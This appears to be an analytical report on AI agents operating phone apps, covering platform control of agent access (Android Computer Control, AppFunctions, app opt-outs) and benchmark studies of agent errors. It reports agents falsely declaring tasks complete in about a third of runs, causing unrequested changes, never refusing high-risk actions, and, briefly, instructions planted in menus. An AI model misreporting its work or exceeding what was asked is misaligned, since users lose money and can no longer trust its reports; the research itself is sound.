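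Alipay is less consistent. It bars ByteDance's Doubao from reading the screen and simulating taps, but its own agent, Abao, does both in outside merchants' mini-programs (small apps that run inside Alipay) if the merchant hasn't built an interface for it. Zhang reports that Alipay includes all merchants by default. Abao differs from Doubao on security, because Alipay runs the platform and should know which taps are Abao's. Still, Alipay's use of the method suggests that it doesn't object to screen-reading agents as such.

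Varakantham suggests paid interfaces and revenue sharing as a way for apps and agents to coexist. Such deals could also test whether a company's security objection to an agent is sincere. If the company later gave the same agent access for a share of the revenue, with no new safeguards, the objection would seem less convincing. But a company might reasonably charge to cover extra fraud, so the terms of the deal would matter.

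The most direct evidence would be the companies' own records. A shop could compare disputed orders, refunds and account thefts on Doubao phones with those on similar phones without the assistant. If agents cause more trouble, publishing the comparison would greatly strengthen the shop's case. Without such figures, it is hard to tell why Meituan's app worked with the assistant in December 2025, when the phone was an experiment, but refused it in 2026, when ordinary consumers could buy one. More phones mean more mistaken orders but also more lost traffic, so the timing fits both explanations.

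Refusals may not even end the technical conflict. On September 24, during the consultation, NaviX Ultra owners received warnings about their device environment and couldn't stay logged in to Tencent's game Honor of Kings. ByteDance said its assistant had performed no operations on Tencent's game systems. Yicai Global reports the cause remains unconfirmed. If Tencent's controls reacted to the phone itself, as they may have done in December, ByteDance's promise to leave the game alone wouldn't have helped the players.

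### Errands for the agent, payments for the user

One compromise would let agents run errands in other companies' apps but leave payments and identity checks to the user. ByteDance promised something close to this in December 2025, and its competitors set similar limits on their own agents. Abao requires separate confirmation for payments and medical insurance, and WeChat gives Xiaowei a dedicated card, which keeps its spending separate from the user's other money.

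This answers much of the banks' case. A customer who has to approve the transfer in person will see the question about the recipient, and the bank can check their face or fingerprint. The agent would still have access to the customer's login before that point, so a bank might reasonably refuse to let it in even to look up a balance.

A task can also cost money before anyone reaches a payment screen. In ByteDance's demonstration of the consumer version, the user asks for a car to the office, and the assistant confirms the usual address, chooses a car type and places the order. A driver may then set off for the wrong address. The assistant's dedicated AI key reads the user's fingerprint, which shows who started the task but not whether the agent understood it. A rule about payments also doesn't stop the agent from messaging the wrong person, which is presumably why WeChat restricts what Xiaowei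 can post and send.

For shopping apps, the compromise also helps to separate the two motives. If an agent searches, compares prices and stops at the checkout, a person still makes the payment but no longer browses, and so misses much of the advertising. A shop that fears only fraudulent payments should be willing to accept such an agent, while one that depends on advertising would still want to keep it out. SAEP already lets developers set limits by page and action, yet Taobao and Pinduoduo are on the list of apps that the assistant may not operate at all. Payment risk alone doesn't explain this, because the ban also covers looking up prices. The two companies may have other security concerns, such as fake orders or mass copying of prices, or they may have found a complete refusal simpler.

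## The view that the operating system should set the routes

ByteDance and the app companies each enforced their own rules on the same phones. ByteDance promised to honour refusals, while the app companies relied on fraud controls that also caught ordinary customers. A third view is that the company behind the operating system, usually Google or Apple outside China, should decide which agents may act, in which apps and by what technical means.

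The main argument for this view is that every tap passes through the operating system on its way to an app. If agents use an official route, Android can tell their taps from a person's, which a bank's app often can't do. Android can also limit an agent to the apps a task needs and record which ones it opened. Users have no good way to inspect an agent before they trust it, and a small restaurant chain can't vet every agent that tries to place an order.

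A common rule also saves a lot of negotiation, because each company has to comply with only one set of terms. Without it, twenty agents and a thousand apps could need 20,000 separate agreements. Android has handled contacts and location this way for years. An app requests access through a standard dialog, the user answers, and the system enforces the answer.

Google has built two routes for agents to complete tasks in third-party apps. In the first, an app declares functions that agents can call, and Google tells developers who do this that they are "fully in control". In the second, a preloaded assistant operates the app's screen through Computer Control, and Google describes the assistant as being in control. *android intelligent os core modules* (2026) reports that the two routes share no code.

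### A Computer Control session

Suppose a user asks a preloaded assistant to order the two margheritas and the salad. The assistant first needs ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL, a privileged permission that assistants from an app store therefore cannot get.

The assistant then requests a session and names the apps it needs to operate. Google allows up to six, which the assistant uses one after another. For dinner, it might name the delivery app and a calendar. According to *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, a chapter of an independent book on Android's source code, each app must be one that the user could open from the home screen, and the assistant can't name the app that manages Android's permissions. Otherwise the assistant could open the permission dialog and press "allow" for itself.

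Android runs one session at a time. A request to start a session fails with an error code if another session is already open or the phone is locked. The limit is inconvenient for users who want to order a taxi and a pizza at the same time, but it stops two assistants from changing the same shopping basket.

Next, Android shows the user a dialog that asks whether the assistant may automate the requested apps. The dialog comes from the system, so the assistant can't choose its wording. For Google's own assistant, Gemini, the user can choose "always allow", "ask every time" or "do not allow", according to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*. The answer covers the assistant's access to the app, but not details such as which pizzeria is the user's usual one.

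If the user agrees, Android opens the delivery app on a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in software and has its own virtual touchscreen and keyboard. The assistant takes screenshots of this display, can read its interface tree, and sends taps, swipes and text to it, while the user keeps reading the news on the real screen. The system can also signal when the app's screen has stopped changing, and it accepts input only from the assistant that owns the session.

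This is much narrower than the permission on the first Doubao phone, which allowed taps in any window. An assistant with a session for a delivery app and a calendar can't open a banking app by mistake. But the delivery app on the virtual display runs with the user's real login, saved addresses and past orders, so a mistaken order there is actually placed.

The user can watch a live copy of the virtual display and take over by touching it. According to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*, a notification will stay visible while Gemini works, and the user won't be able to dismiss it. Text that 9to5Google found in a version of Android 16 suggests that if the user tries to open the app that the assistant is using, a warning will offer to stop the task first. Android can also notify the launcher, the app that draws the home screen, that an agent is operating a particular app. The same notice would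 be useful to a bank, which could then treat an agent's session differently from a customer's.

The last step is handing control to the user, which Google suggests for confirming transactions and for content that the user has to acknowledge. Gemini may also ask the user to take over to sign in, create an account or enter a password, and it is designed to ask for confirmation before it messages a driver or changes a delivery address. Even if these stops work as intended, a task can leave changes in an app. Google warns that if the user doesn't complete an order Gemini has prepared, the items may stay in the basket.

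### Google's list of permitted apps

Google picks the apps before the user does, although the dialog gives the impression that the choice is the user's. *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a list that Google's servers send to phones with Android 17. Each entry contains an app's package name, which Android uses to identify it, and its signing certificate, which shows who published it. A fake delivery app can copy the name but not the certificate, so Gemini won't operate it.

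The list has grown quickly. Gemini's task automation started in March 2026 with Lyft, Uber, Grubhub, DoorDash, Uber Eats and Starbucks. In July Google cited more than 40 apps. On the stable version of Android 17, Siddiqui counted 106 on November 10 and 114 two days later. Phones with a test version called Canary received another 20. *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps for people* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google also extended the feature that week, still in beta, to adults in the UK, India and Japan with a Pixel 10, Pixel 11 or Galaxy S26.

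Gemini can't automate apps that aren't on the list, and it can't yet directly operate some that are, such as Microsoft Word and Outlook. In India, it can order from Zomato and Blinkit but not from their rivals Swiggy and Zepto. When Siddiqui asked for a dish from a nearby restaurant on Zomato, Gemini got past a screen about dark mode, found the dish, chose the right portion and stopped for payment. A free dessert also ended up in the basket. Siddiqui was pleased, but few people would be if they had to pay for the extra item.

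Google has good reasons to start with a short list. Because the list comes from its servers, Google can presumably drop an app without waiting for a new version of Android. It can also begin with apps where mistakes are fairly minor, since ordering the wrong meal is much less serious than transferring money to the wrong person. But the list already includes Slack and Microsoft Teams, where an agent could one day send an embarrassing message to a whole department.

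Even with the list, Gemini can make mistakes. Google warns on its help page that Gemini may tap the wrong button, add the wrong quantity or buy something without permission. It describes monitoring as the most important protection and holds the user responsible for mistakes, including unexpected purchases. This weakens the case for letting the platform decide, because Google chooses what the assistant can do and in which apps, but leaves the user to supervise it and bear any losses.

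### Whether an app can decline

Google's guide to Computer Control describes no way for developers to opt their apps out of being controlled by an assistant. The app needs no changes, and once the user grants permission, the assistant works out how to navigate it. The guide says an assistant "may choose to limit the set of target apps", which leaves that choice to the assistant's maker.

In practice, an app company may have more say than that. Google (2026) said on its developer blog in February that it was working with a small set of app developers, and such a company can presumably ask Google to leave its app off the list. It isn't public whether the owners of all 114 apps agreed, or whether Swiggy is missing because it refused. ByteDance's procedure is clearer, because a developer who objects to Doubao can file a refusal and check the weekly list to confirm that ByteDance recorded it.

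Companies can also avoid screen automation indirectly. Gemini can work with certain services through links called Connected Apps, without tapping through the screen. According to Google's help page, Gemini uses such a link where one exists, and screen automation won't work on apps that are available this way. A company that objects mainly to simulated taps could therefore offer a connection instead, though this doesn't help a company that wants no agent at all.

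The developers of the messaging app Signal want the operating system to set the routes. In November 2026 they introduced a workaround, which *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (Whittaker, 2026) presents as a defence against assistants that capture what is on the screen. On Android, Signal now turns on its screenshot blocking the first time it detects an assistant trying to read its screen. *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri From Reading* (Rudra, 2026) notes that not every Android phone gets the protection, because it depends on Signal detecting the assistant. Users who do get it cannot take their own screenshots inside Signal unless they turn the protection off (Keverenge, 2026, *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning*).

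Signal would prefer a documented switch that let developers opt their apps out of access by AI systems. It has been asking for one since 2025, when it blocked screenshots to counter Recall, a Windows feature that stored pictures of the screen. At the time, Signal warned that it would have to abandon any platform that stopped being suitable for private messaging. The request fits the platform view because only the maker of the operating system can build a switch that works against every assistant on the phone. The switch would also give app companies the veto that defenders of the user's choice dislike.

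Apple has given this control to users instead. Siri AI, the version of Siri that arrived with iOS 27, can read the content of apps and answer questions about what is on the screen. Since iOS 27.2, users can stop Siri AI from reading an app's content or seeing it on the screen by adding the app to a list called Excluded Apps, according to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026). The list replaced older, more scattered controls, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had campaigned for something like it, according to Klosowski's *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* (2026). Someone who excludes Messages can no longer ask Siri AI to read a text aloud or reply to it. Developers have no equivalent setting, so Signal blocks screenshots by default on iPhones too. Apple doesn't offer Siri AI on iPhones in the EU or mainland China.

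Android users may soon get something similar. Google has promised a setting, due later in 2026, for turning on Gemini's automation app by app. But Gemini can also read the current screen when a user asks about it, and the setting for screen reading covers all apps together, according to *iOS 27.2 的 Siri AI 排除 App 設定* (2026). A user who wants Gemini to explain a recipe but never to see a Signal chat has to remember not to call it up while the chat is on screen.

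### Closing the accessibility route

Google's rules would have little effect if any agent could bypass them through an accessibility service, which can read and operate nearly every app on the phone without a session, a list or a virtual display. This is the background to the Play store's ban on autonomous apps that use these services, which has been in force since January 2026. Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* describes the ban as a clarification of existing rules, though it has large consequences for agents.

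The rule lets an app follow a fixed script that a person wrote, of the form "If Trigger X occurs, perform Action Y", but not plan the steps itself. A script that turns on silent mode when a calendar meeting starts would probably pass, but an agent that is told "order my usual" and works out the taps itself would not. Even a fixed script must serve a narrow purpose that the user clearly understands. Its developer must also explain in the app how it uses the service, get the user's active consent, and send Google a video of how it works.

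The exemption for verified accessibility tools covers only autonomous actions that serve their core purpose of assisting people with disabilities. Google's examples include screen readers, Braille systems, and switch or voice control for people with motor impairments. A company could therefore publish an agent that orders taxis for people with severe tremors, but it couldn't sell the same software to commuters without disabilities.

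The exemption has little to do with how dangerous the software is. An agent for blind users can order from the wrong restaurant as easily as a general assistant can, and its user may find the mistake harder to spot. Google presumably accepts the risk because these users have fewer alternatives, which seems right. But a person with a mild tremor, who could manage well with a general assistant, also has to find a specialist tool or use whatever came with the phone.

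The rule applies only to apps that Google distributes through its Play store, which isn't available in mainland China. This helps explain why the argument there was between ByteDance and the app companies, with no platform owner to settle it.

### Calling a function instead of tapping

With both Computer Control and accessibility services, the agent has to navigate screens designed for people. Declared functions, called AppFunctions on Android, avoid this. The agent uses one by making a typed call, a message that names the function and supplies a value of the right type for each piece of information the function needs.

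Suppose the delivery app declares a function for placing an order, with fields for the restaurant, the dishes, the quantities, the address and the time. Android adds the description to an index when the user installs the app, so that agents can search for it. *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control* sets out what happens when an agent makes the call:

1. Android checks that the agent has the necessary permission and is on a list of approved agents.
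2. It checks that the user, or the system in advance, has given this agent access to this app.
3. It checks that the function is switched on. The app's developer can switch it off at any time.
4. It passes the call to the app, together with the agent's name and signing details.
5. The app runs its own code and returns a result or an error.

Android can also keep a history of which agent called which app, when, and for how long.

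The fourth step solves much of the banks' problem. A bank that receives a typed call knows which agent made it. The bank could set a lower limit for such transfers or ask for a fingerprint, and it can leave out any function it considers too risky. An app can also refuse simply by declaring no functions, since agents then have nothing to call.

Typed calls remove the errors that come from the screen. Unlike a tap, a call that contains the restaurant's identifier reaches the right restaurant even if a banner has just pushed the list down by a row. A window from another app can't intercept the call either. The agent also doesn't have to judge from a screenshot whether the order went through, because the app can return a specific error if, for example, the address field is empty.

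However, the model still chooses the values it passes to a function. If it misunderstands "the usual place", it will order from the wrong pizzeria, and the function will accept a quantity of three even if the user wanted two. Text from strangers also remains a problem. The agent needs the menu before it can order, and a function that returns the menu also returns whatever the restaurant wrote in it, which could include instructions to the agent.

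Functions can introduce new errors. If the phone loses its connection after the restaurant receives an order but before the confirmation arrives, an agent that tries again may buy dinner twice. Android gives the agent only one answer to each call, but the second attempt is a new call, so the delivery app has to recognize the duplicate. An agent that calls a function instead of using the app's screens may also skip a safeguard. If a bank asks customers on screen whether they know the recipient, it would have to build that question into the function too, or a customer on the phone with a scammer posing as a police officer would never see it.

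Developers can also offer functions from their own servers, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI systems to outside software. One MCP server can serve assistants on Android and other platforms, with little involvement from the phone's operating system. Connectors such as Google's Connected Apps build this kind of link into an assistant, and the user decides which accounts to link. The assistant's maker and the app company set the terms of these connections, so widespread use of connectors would resemble dual authorization more than platform control.

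Most apps still offer agents no functions, partly because the tools are new. Google opened its Connected Apps Platform to developers only on October 28, 2026, and only as a preview, according to Diaz (2026), in *'Connected Apps Platform' preview for devs, but users are getting more, too*. Functions also take work to build and maintain. A delivery app would need separate functions for splitting a bill, swapping a topping and complaining about cold food. Developers gain little while only approved agents can call the functions, and an app funded by advertising loses the chance to show ads when an agent calls a function instead of the user opening the app.

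Computer Control may make this worse. It requires no work from the developer, so a restaurant chain that does nothing may still receive orders from Gemini. Google slightly offsets this by using a connection first where one exists. That gives companies that dislike Gemini tapping through their apps a reason to build a connection, but not companies that are happy with the taps.

### Who gets to be the agent

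One objection is that Google writes rules that favour assistants like its own. An independent agent can't hold the Computer Control permission, because no phone maker has preloaded it. It can't use an accessibility service and also be in the Play store. It can't call AppFunctions unless it is on the list of approved agents, which phones receive from a server. Coati, which works through an accessibility service, could neither hold the Computer Control permission nor be in the Play store, however well it performed.

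An independent developer has two options left. It can use MCP servers, which only some companies offer, or persuade a phone maker to preload its agent, as ByteDance did with ZTE. Most phone makers turned ByteDance down, and a start-up would probably have less success.

Any phone maker can preload an assistant and give it the permission, so the rules don't favour Google alone. But Google's list of apps exists for Gemini, and Apple appears to use Gemini models in Siri AI, according to *apples siri ai or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026). If so, Google contributes to the built-in assistants on both of the main phone systems.

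Google responds by citing security, which is also its reason for the Play rule. Autonomous apps that can reach nearly every screen are a serious risk, and Computer Control reduces that risk through its named apps, separate display and system dialog. Google is also working on safeguards against planted instructions, and it plans to show users which assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used.

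That is a good argument against broad access through accessibility services, but a weaker one for reserving the narrow route to preloaded assistants, because the same dialog, display and six-app limit would restrain an independent agent just as well. Google could answer that criminals are good at persuading people to press "allow", and that a phone maker risks its reputation by preloading something harmful. But these are reasons to check agents before they get the permission. Google already verifies accessibility tools, which receive wider powers than a Computer Control session gives, so it could presumably verify agents too.

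Google says it wants Android to be an open platform on which outside developers can build trusted agents, but it has given no date for opening Computer Control to them. Competition law may affect this, at least in Europe. For now, a user who distrusts Gemini but wants an agent to order dinner has to buy a phone with a different assistant built in.

The same power affects the companies that receive the orders. When someone in Delhi asks Gemini to get dinner, it can order through Zomato but not Swiggy, whatever their prices. Google may have a harmless reason, such as an unfinished test. But it hasn't published the criteria for its list or even the list itself, so a restaurant that depends on Swiggy for customers can't find out the reason.

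## How often agents do things nobody asked for

Each of the three views relies on an assumption about agents' mistakes. People who think the user's permission is enough assume that agents mostly stick to what the user asked for. App companies that want a veto assume that mistakes are common or serious enough to justify one. Google holds users responsible for what Gemini does in their apps, which is reasonable only if users can spot its mistakes. Agents make mistakes even when there is no attacker, the user means well and the app is ordinary.

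Most tests of agents count only failures to complete the task. They leave out side effects, which are changes to an app, account or phone that the task did not call for, and problems caused by unclear requests. An agent asked to order two margheritas and a salad fails if it gets stuck on the list of restaurants. If it orders the right food but also signs the user up for marketing messages, the sign-up is a side effect. If the user asks for food from "the usual place", the request may be unclear, and the agent has to guess which pizzeria that is. These problems can overlap, since an agent that gives up at the checkout has failed and may also leave a full basket behind.

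### Comparing the phone before and after

*MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, May 2026) measured side effects directly, using a simulated Android phone that runs in a web browser. The phone has 28 apps, including imitations of WeChat, Alipay, eBay and Spotify. It has no real accounts or money, so an agent can transfer large sums or delete an account without harming anyone.

The simulator keeps everything an agent can change, such as messages, balances and settings, in one structured record. Public content such as product listings sits in a separate layer that the agent can't alter. Before each task, the simulator resets the phone to a known state. The agent then works from screenshots alone until it declares success, gives up or runs out of steps. A program then compares the whole record with its state before the task. Each task has its own definition of success and of the changes it permits,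 and any other change counts as an unexpected side effect.

One task is to turn on the 7:30 alarm, so the expected change is that alarm going from off to on. If the agent has also switched off the 8:00 alarm, the comparison will show it, even though the user got the alarm they wanted. The developers carried out every task by hand and checked that the program accepted other valid ways of finishing.

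Screenshots are much worse at catching such changes. If an agent sends a stray WeChat message and then moves on to Alipay, the final screenshot shows only Alipay. A full series of screenshots can also miss a change, because one tap may alter a setting that the app displays on a different page. Whoever reads the screenshots can also misread them. When Wu, Hao and colleagues ran agents on a real phone and had an AI model judge the screenshots, it misjudged 12 of 118 runs. A second model also misjudged 12 runs, though not all the same ones. Both models only had to decide whether the task had succeeded, which is probably easier than noticing that something else had changed.

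The team tested nine models on 256 tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks wrongly declared complete | Runs with side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8% | 34.0% | 5.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.0% | 33.6% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 45.7% | 34.0% | 14.5% |
| AutoGLM-Phone-9B | 20.0% | 39.6% | 12.6% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 15.4% | 22.9% | 7.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Think | 15.1% | 30.4% | 14.1% |
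| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 13.8% | 38.6% | 11.0% |
| Step-GUI-4B | 12.9% | 37.0% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 9.4% | 15.9% | 10.0% |

More capable agents did not always cause fewer side effects. Qwen3.6-Plus completed nearly half of the tasks but had the highest rate of side effects, about three times that of Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. UI-Venus and GUI-Owl completed almost the same share of tasks, yet GUI-Owl caused side effects nearly twice as often.

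One possible reason is that a weak agent often gets stuck before it can change much, while a better one gets further into the app and has more chances to do damage. The rate per run therefore makes weak agents look better than they are. For every 100 tasks they completed, Gemini and Doubao each had about 9 runs with side effects, Qwen3.6-Plus had 32, and the weakest model, Qwen3-VL-4B, had 106. By that measure, more capable agents usually do better, though Qwen3.6-Plus did much worse than Gemini and Doubao despite being a capable agent.

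False reports of success were far more common than side effects. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly reported success on about a third of all tasks. A user who believes such a report has no reason to check it, so if an agent wrongly reports that it has cancelled a subscription, the user may not find out until the next bill.

Wu, Hao and colleagues also looked at 14 high-risk tasks, including payments, large transfers, bulk deletions and closing an account. Gemini completed 68% of these, and the team found no run in which any model explicitly refused. The researchers had asked for these actions, so they weren't unintended. But an agent that closes an account without refusing when asked will probably do the same when it has misunderstood the request.

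Training can discourage side effects, but how much depends on the penalty. When the team trained Qwen3-VL-4B in the simulator, a run that reached its goal with side effects still earned 80% of the reward it would have earned without them. The penalty was the same whether the agent had changed the screen brightness or messaged the wrong person, though a user would be unlikely to consider these equally serious.

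### What the rates mean over twenty tasks

Even a low rate of side effects per task makes one likely over repeated use. Suppose a user gives an agent 20 tasks a month, roughly one for every working day. If each task has the same chance *p* of a side effect, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one side effect in a month is 1 − (1 − *p*)^20. This is about 62% at the lowest rate in *MobileGym*, 4.7%, and about 96% at the highest, 14.5%. On average, the user would have about one affected task a month at the lowest rate and about three at the highest.

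But the tasks probably aren't independent. People often order the same coffee from the same shop, and an agent that does this without side effects on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday. Another user's favourite app may have a confusing page that causes a side effect every time. If side effects cluster like this, the average number per user stays the same, but fewer users have any, and those who do have more.

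The rates may not carry over to real phones either. Wu, Hao and colleagues included many hard tasks to separate strong models from weak ones, and 36% of the tasks involve more than one app. In one, the agent has to find the cheapest new AirPods on eBay, calculate how much money would be left in the user's Alipay account after buying them, and write the result in a note. Everyday tasks such as ordering a coffee are much easier. But real apps also have advertisements, pop-ups, fraud checks and slow connections, most of which the simulator didn't include. It is hard to say which difference affects the rates more.

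The counts are also small. Doubao's 4.7% comes from 12 tasks in a single run of the test. With chance alone, its true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 8%, which would change the 62% to between about 40% and 80%. Google has released newer models since Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they may do better.

The biggest gap is that the sum treats all side effects alike. One side effect in twenty tasks may be acceptable if the agent wrongly changes a font size, but not if it sends a private photo to a colleague. The owner of a messaging app would need the rate for each kind of harm to judge whether agents are safe enough for the app.

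### Why high scores on AndroidWorld don't settle it

Agents look considerably better on AndroidWorld than in MobileGym, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.8%. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports AndroidWorld scores of 82.6% for its own agent and 80.2% for Gemini 3.1, and Coati scored even higher.

AndroidWorld's tasks mostly use system tools and simple open-source apps, such as a recipe book or an expense tracker. These are less cluttered than a typical shopping app, which can make a large difference to results. *HyMobileAgent* reports on an agent that completed 82.6% of AndroidWorld's tasks but only 42.0% of a different set of tasks on physical phones, in Chinese mobile settings.

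The scores also depend on who measures them. The agent FinalRun has a published score of 97.4%, but *AndroidFlux* (2026) measured 71.6%. Even within *AndroidFlux*, two measurements of the agent GUI-Owl-1.5-32B gave 75.9% and 66.4%. How the agent controls the phone also matters. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 completed 71.8% of AndroidWorld tasks by typing commands instead of tapping. *HyMobileAgent* lists the same model at 56.0%.

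Agents are getting better at finishing tasks, including hard ones. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (July 2026) reports that its agent completed 82.1% of tasks on the screen-operated part of MobileWorld, a more difficult test with long tasks that span several apps. The agent reached 85.5% when allowed twice as many steps. The older GUI-Owl-1.5-32B scored 56.5%.

A high AndroidWorld score is weak evidence that an agent avoids side effects. AndroidWorld uses ADB to check for the requested result but, unlike MobileGym, doesn't compare the whole phone before and after. An agent that saves the right recipe and also turns on airplane mode could still pass. This matters more as success rates approach 100%, because the remaining harm may be in runs that the test counts as successes.

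Some figures behind the AndroidWorld scores are more useful to a user than the average. Ying and colleagues found false completions in 5.4% of Coati's runs, 7.5% of the agent Midscene's and 14.5% of FinalRun's. They also ran Coati on the test three times, and it solved 95 of the 116 tasks (81.9%) every time, which is more relevant to someone who wants the same errand done each week.

Human checkers for *AndroidFlux* confirmed that the agent MobileRun recovered from its first error in 54 of 80 cases, while Mobile-Agent-v3-7B did so in 31. A test that checks only the end result gives full credit when an agent recovers, even if the mistake had effects that can't be undone. An agent can delete a duplicate contact it created, but it can't take back a message that a friend has already read.

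### When the phone gets in the way

Ordinary phones interrupt people all the time, and some are set up in ways that an agent has rarely seen. Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, added such disturbances to AndroidWorld. They paired each of the 116 tasks with one of 24 disturbances and ran eight open-source agents with and without them. The disturbances fall into three groups:

- changes to the display, such as large text, dark mode or a sideways screen
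- problems with the agent's actions, such as a delayed tap, a lost tap or a frozen app
- interruptions, such as advertisements, permission requests, update prompts and notifications

Every agent's overall success rate fell, by between 13 and 36 percentage points. The largest version of GUI-Owl-1.5 dropped from about 68% to 43%. Being larger helped little, since the 32-billion-parameter version of the older GUI-Owl lost more than the 7-billion-parameter one.

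Message notifications caused some of the worst drops in success. Across six of the agents, average success on the affected tasks fell from 73% to 13% when a notification appeared. The figure seems to rest on only five tasks, so it is rough, but it is still worrying because phones receive messages all day. A more compact display cut average success from 59% to 13%. Lost and delayed taps did less harm, mainly because agents tend to try again when nothing happens.

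Liu and colleagues reviewed the failed runs by hand and found four recurring patterns. In the first, the agent taps where a button would normally be, misses because the layout has changed, and repeats the tap, sometimes dozens of times. In the second, a tap has no effect but the agent continues as if it had worked, and may end by reporting success. In the third, the agent treats an interruption as part of its task. One agent, asked to record an audio clip, followed a security pop-up into the phone's security settings and never returned to the recorder. In the fourth, the agent closes the pop-up correctly but then loses track of its task.

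The study didn't measure side effects, but the patterns behind the failures it measured could easily cause them too. Repeated taps do nothing on an empty part of the screen, but on a plus button they might add twelve pizzas to the basket. An agent that opens the security settings by mistake can change them. If a tap meant to clear the basket doesn't register and the agent proceeds as if it had, it may order yesterday's food along with today's. The observation-to-action gap can cause similar mistakes.

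The disturbances don't cause all of the agents' difficulties. Liu and colleagues added a check before each step, in which the same model looks for signs of the four patterns and tries to recover. With this check, one agent's failures fell from 60 to 50 on disturbed phones and from 44 to 35 on undisturbed ones. The study didn't include the big companies' best models, which may cope better with pop-ups.

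### Unclear and impossible requests

MobileGym's developers checked that their instructions were unambiguous, so the side effects in that test arose from clear requests. *AmbiBench* (2026) instead uses requests at four levels of clarity: detailed, standard, incomplete and ambiguous. A detailed request for dinner might give the restaurant, dishes, address and time, while an incomplete one might omit the restaurant.

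*AmbiBench* also tests whether an agent can work out what the user wants by asking questions during the task, and it finds that asking helps. Many tests don't let agents ask questions. The general-purpose models in MobileGym, for example, could not ask the user anything. Developers who rely on such tests have little reason to train agents to recognize when to ask.

Too many questions would be as tiresome as too many confirmations, so a sensible agent would ask only when a wrong guess would waste money or be hard to undo. For example, it should ask which pizzeria the user means, because the question takes a few seconds to answer and an order from the wrong place can spoil an evening. It can choose between paper and cloth napkins without asking.

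Guesses are also hard to score. If a user has ordered from one pizzeria nine times and from another once, most people would pick the first without asking. An agent that does the same makes a mistake if the user meant the second, but a reasonable one. *AmbiBench* leaves such judgements to a group of AI models, whose ratings correlated strongly with those of people.

Other requests are clear but impossible, because the phone lacks the function or the agent can't use it. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, give the example of an agent that takes a wrong path after such a request and accidentally resets the phone. The agent should instead stop and tell the user, which requires recognizing that the request is outside its abilities. The team tested how well five existing methods detect such requests.

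Each method was set to accept 95% of the tasks that resembled the agent's training. At that setting, the best method on phones also accepted 48.9% of the tasks it should have rejected, and the best method in web browsers accepted 31.8%.

Wu, Cheng and colleagues measured whether a detector flagged a task, so the 48.9% isn't the share of agents that went on to do something harmful. The tasks that detectors were meant to reject came from other collections of GUI tasks, and many of them could presumably be done. The experiment therefore shows that the methods are poor at noticing unfamiliar tasks, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when a user asks the agent to press a button that doesn't exist. The team's own detector was almost perfect on the phone tasks, but it may partly have learned to tell one collection from another.

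### What users and reviewers report

Tests with a fixed list of tasks can miss mistakes that nobody anticipated. User reports can reveal some of these mistakes, but the best collection so far, *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), is mostly about agents that browse the web rather than agents on phones. It draws on 221 Reddit posts and interviews with 14 people, a few of whom had also used agents on Android.

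Some of the mistakes would be just as likely on a phone. One agent accidentally ordered two items without telling its user. Another was supposed to find flights on the 19th and 26th but selected the 18th and 27th. A third clicked the button that stopped a long screen recording, and the user lost all the footage. An agent asked to create a spreadsheet made a survey instead. Agents also guessed missing details, ordering too much when the user gave no quantity or entering "example" as an address.

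A confirmation before payment might have caught the duplicate order, but not the lost recording.

These reports can't show how common such mistakes are. Zhang, Chen and colleagues looked specifically for problems and discarded posts that only described what an agent could do. People are also more likely to post about a lost recording than about an uneventful grocery order, and they can't report mistakes they don't notice, which probably include many changed settings.

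In the review *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) tried Gemini, a product people can already use on their phones, with Uber, Blinkit and Zomato in November 2026. When asked about rides to the airport, Gemini listed the options with their prices and confirmed that there was no surge pricing. It also added groceries to a basket and repeated an old coffee order, though both tasks took some back-and-forth.

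林 (2026), in *外媒實測Gemini在Pixel 10代辦*, reports that when Singh wanted to reorder a coffee, Gemini at one point put an entire earlier order in the basket. Gemini also scrolled too far when choosing a pick-up or delivery time, selected some wrong products, and accepted substitutes that Singh didn't want. The shopping improved once Singh told it to go by previous purchases.

The coffee mistake was a wrong guess about an ambiguous request. "The same as last time" could mean the coffee or everything that came with it, and a person might also have got it wrong. Such requests are ordinary enough that Google's own help page lists "Reorder my last coffee" as something to ask Gemini. Google also warns there that Gemini may report a task as done when it isn't, which was the most common problem in MobileGym.

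The free dessert in Siddiqui's Zomato basket is harder to classify. A program that strictly compares the phone's state before and after might count it as a side effect, but only the user can say whether it was a mistake. Siddiqui was happy to have it, so it wasn't an unintended interaction. Zomato or the restaurant may also have added it automatically as a promotion, in which case someone ordering by hand would have got it too.

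## Whether the tap reaches the app the agent saw

Suppose a user asks an agent to text a friend. The agent types the message and takes a screenshot, and the model correctly decides to tap the send button. While the model is deciding, a call comes in and the call screen opens over the chat. The tap lands on the answer button. The caller can now hear the room, the message isn't sent, and the user may not know about either.

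Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, open their study with a call like this one. The request was clear, the model understood the screen, and the caller did nothing wrong. The problem is the observation-to-action gap, W:

W = time of action − time of observation

Most of W is the time the model takes to choose an action, including the trip to a server and back. The agent relies on the screen staying the same throughout W, which Android doesn't guarantee.

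People also have a gap between looking and tapping, and most phone users have at some point hit an advertisement that loaded just as their finger came down. But a person keeps watching the screen while moving and can react within a fraction of a second, whereas an agent sees nothing between screenshots.

### Why Android doesn't stop the tap

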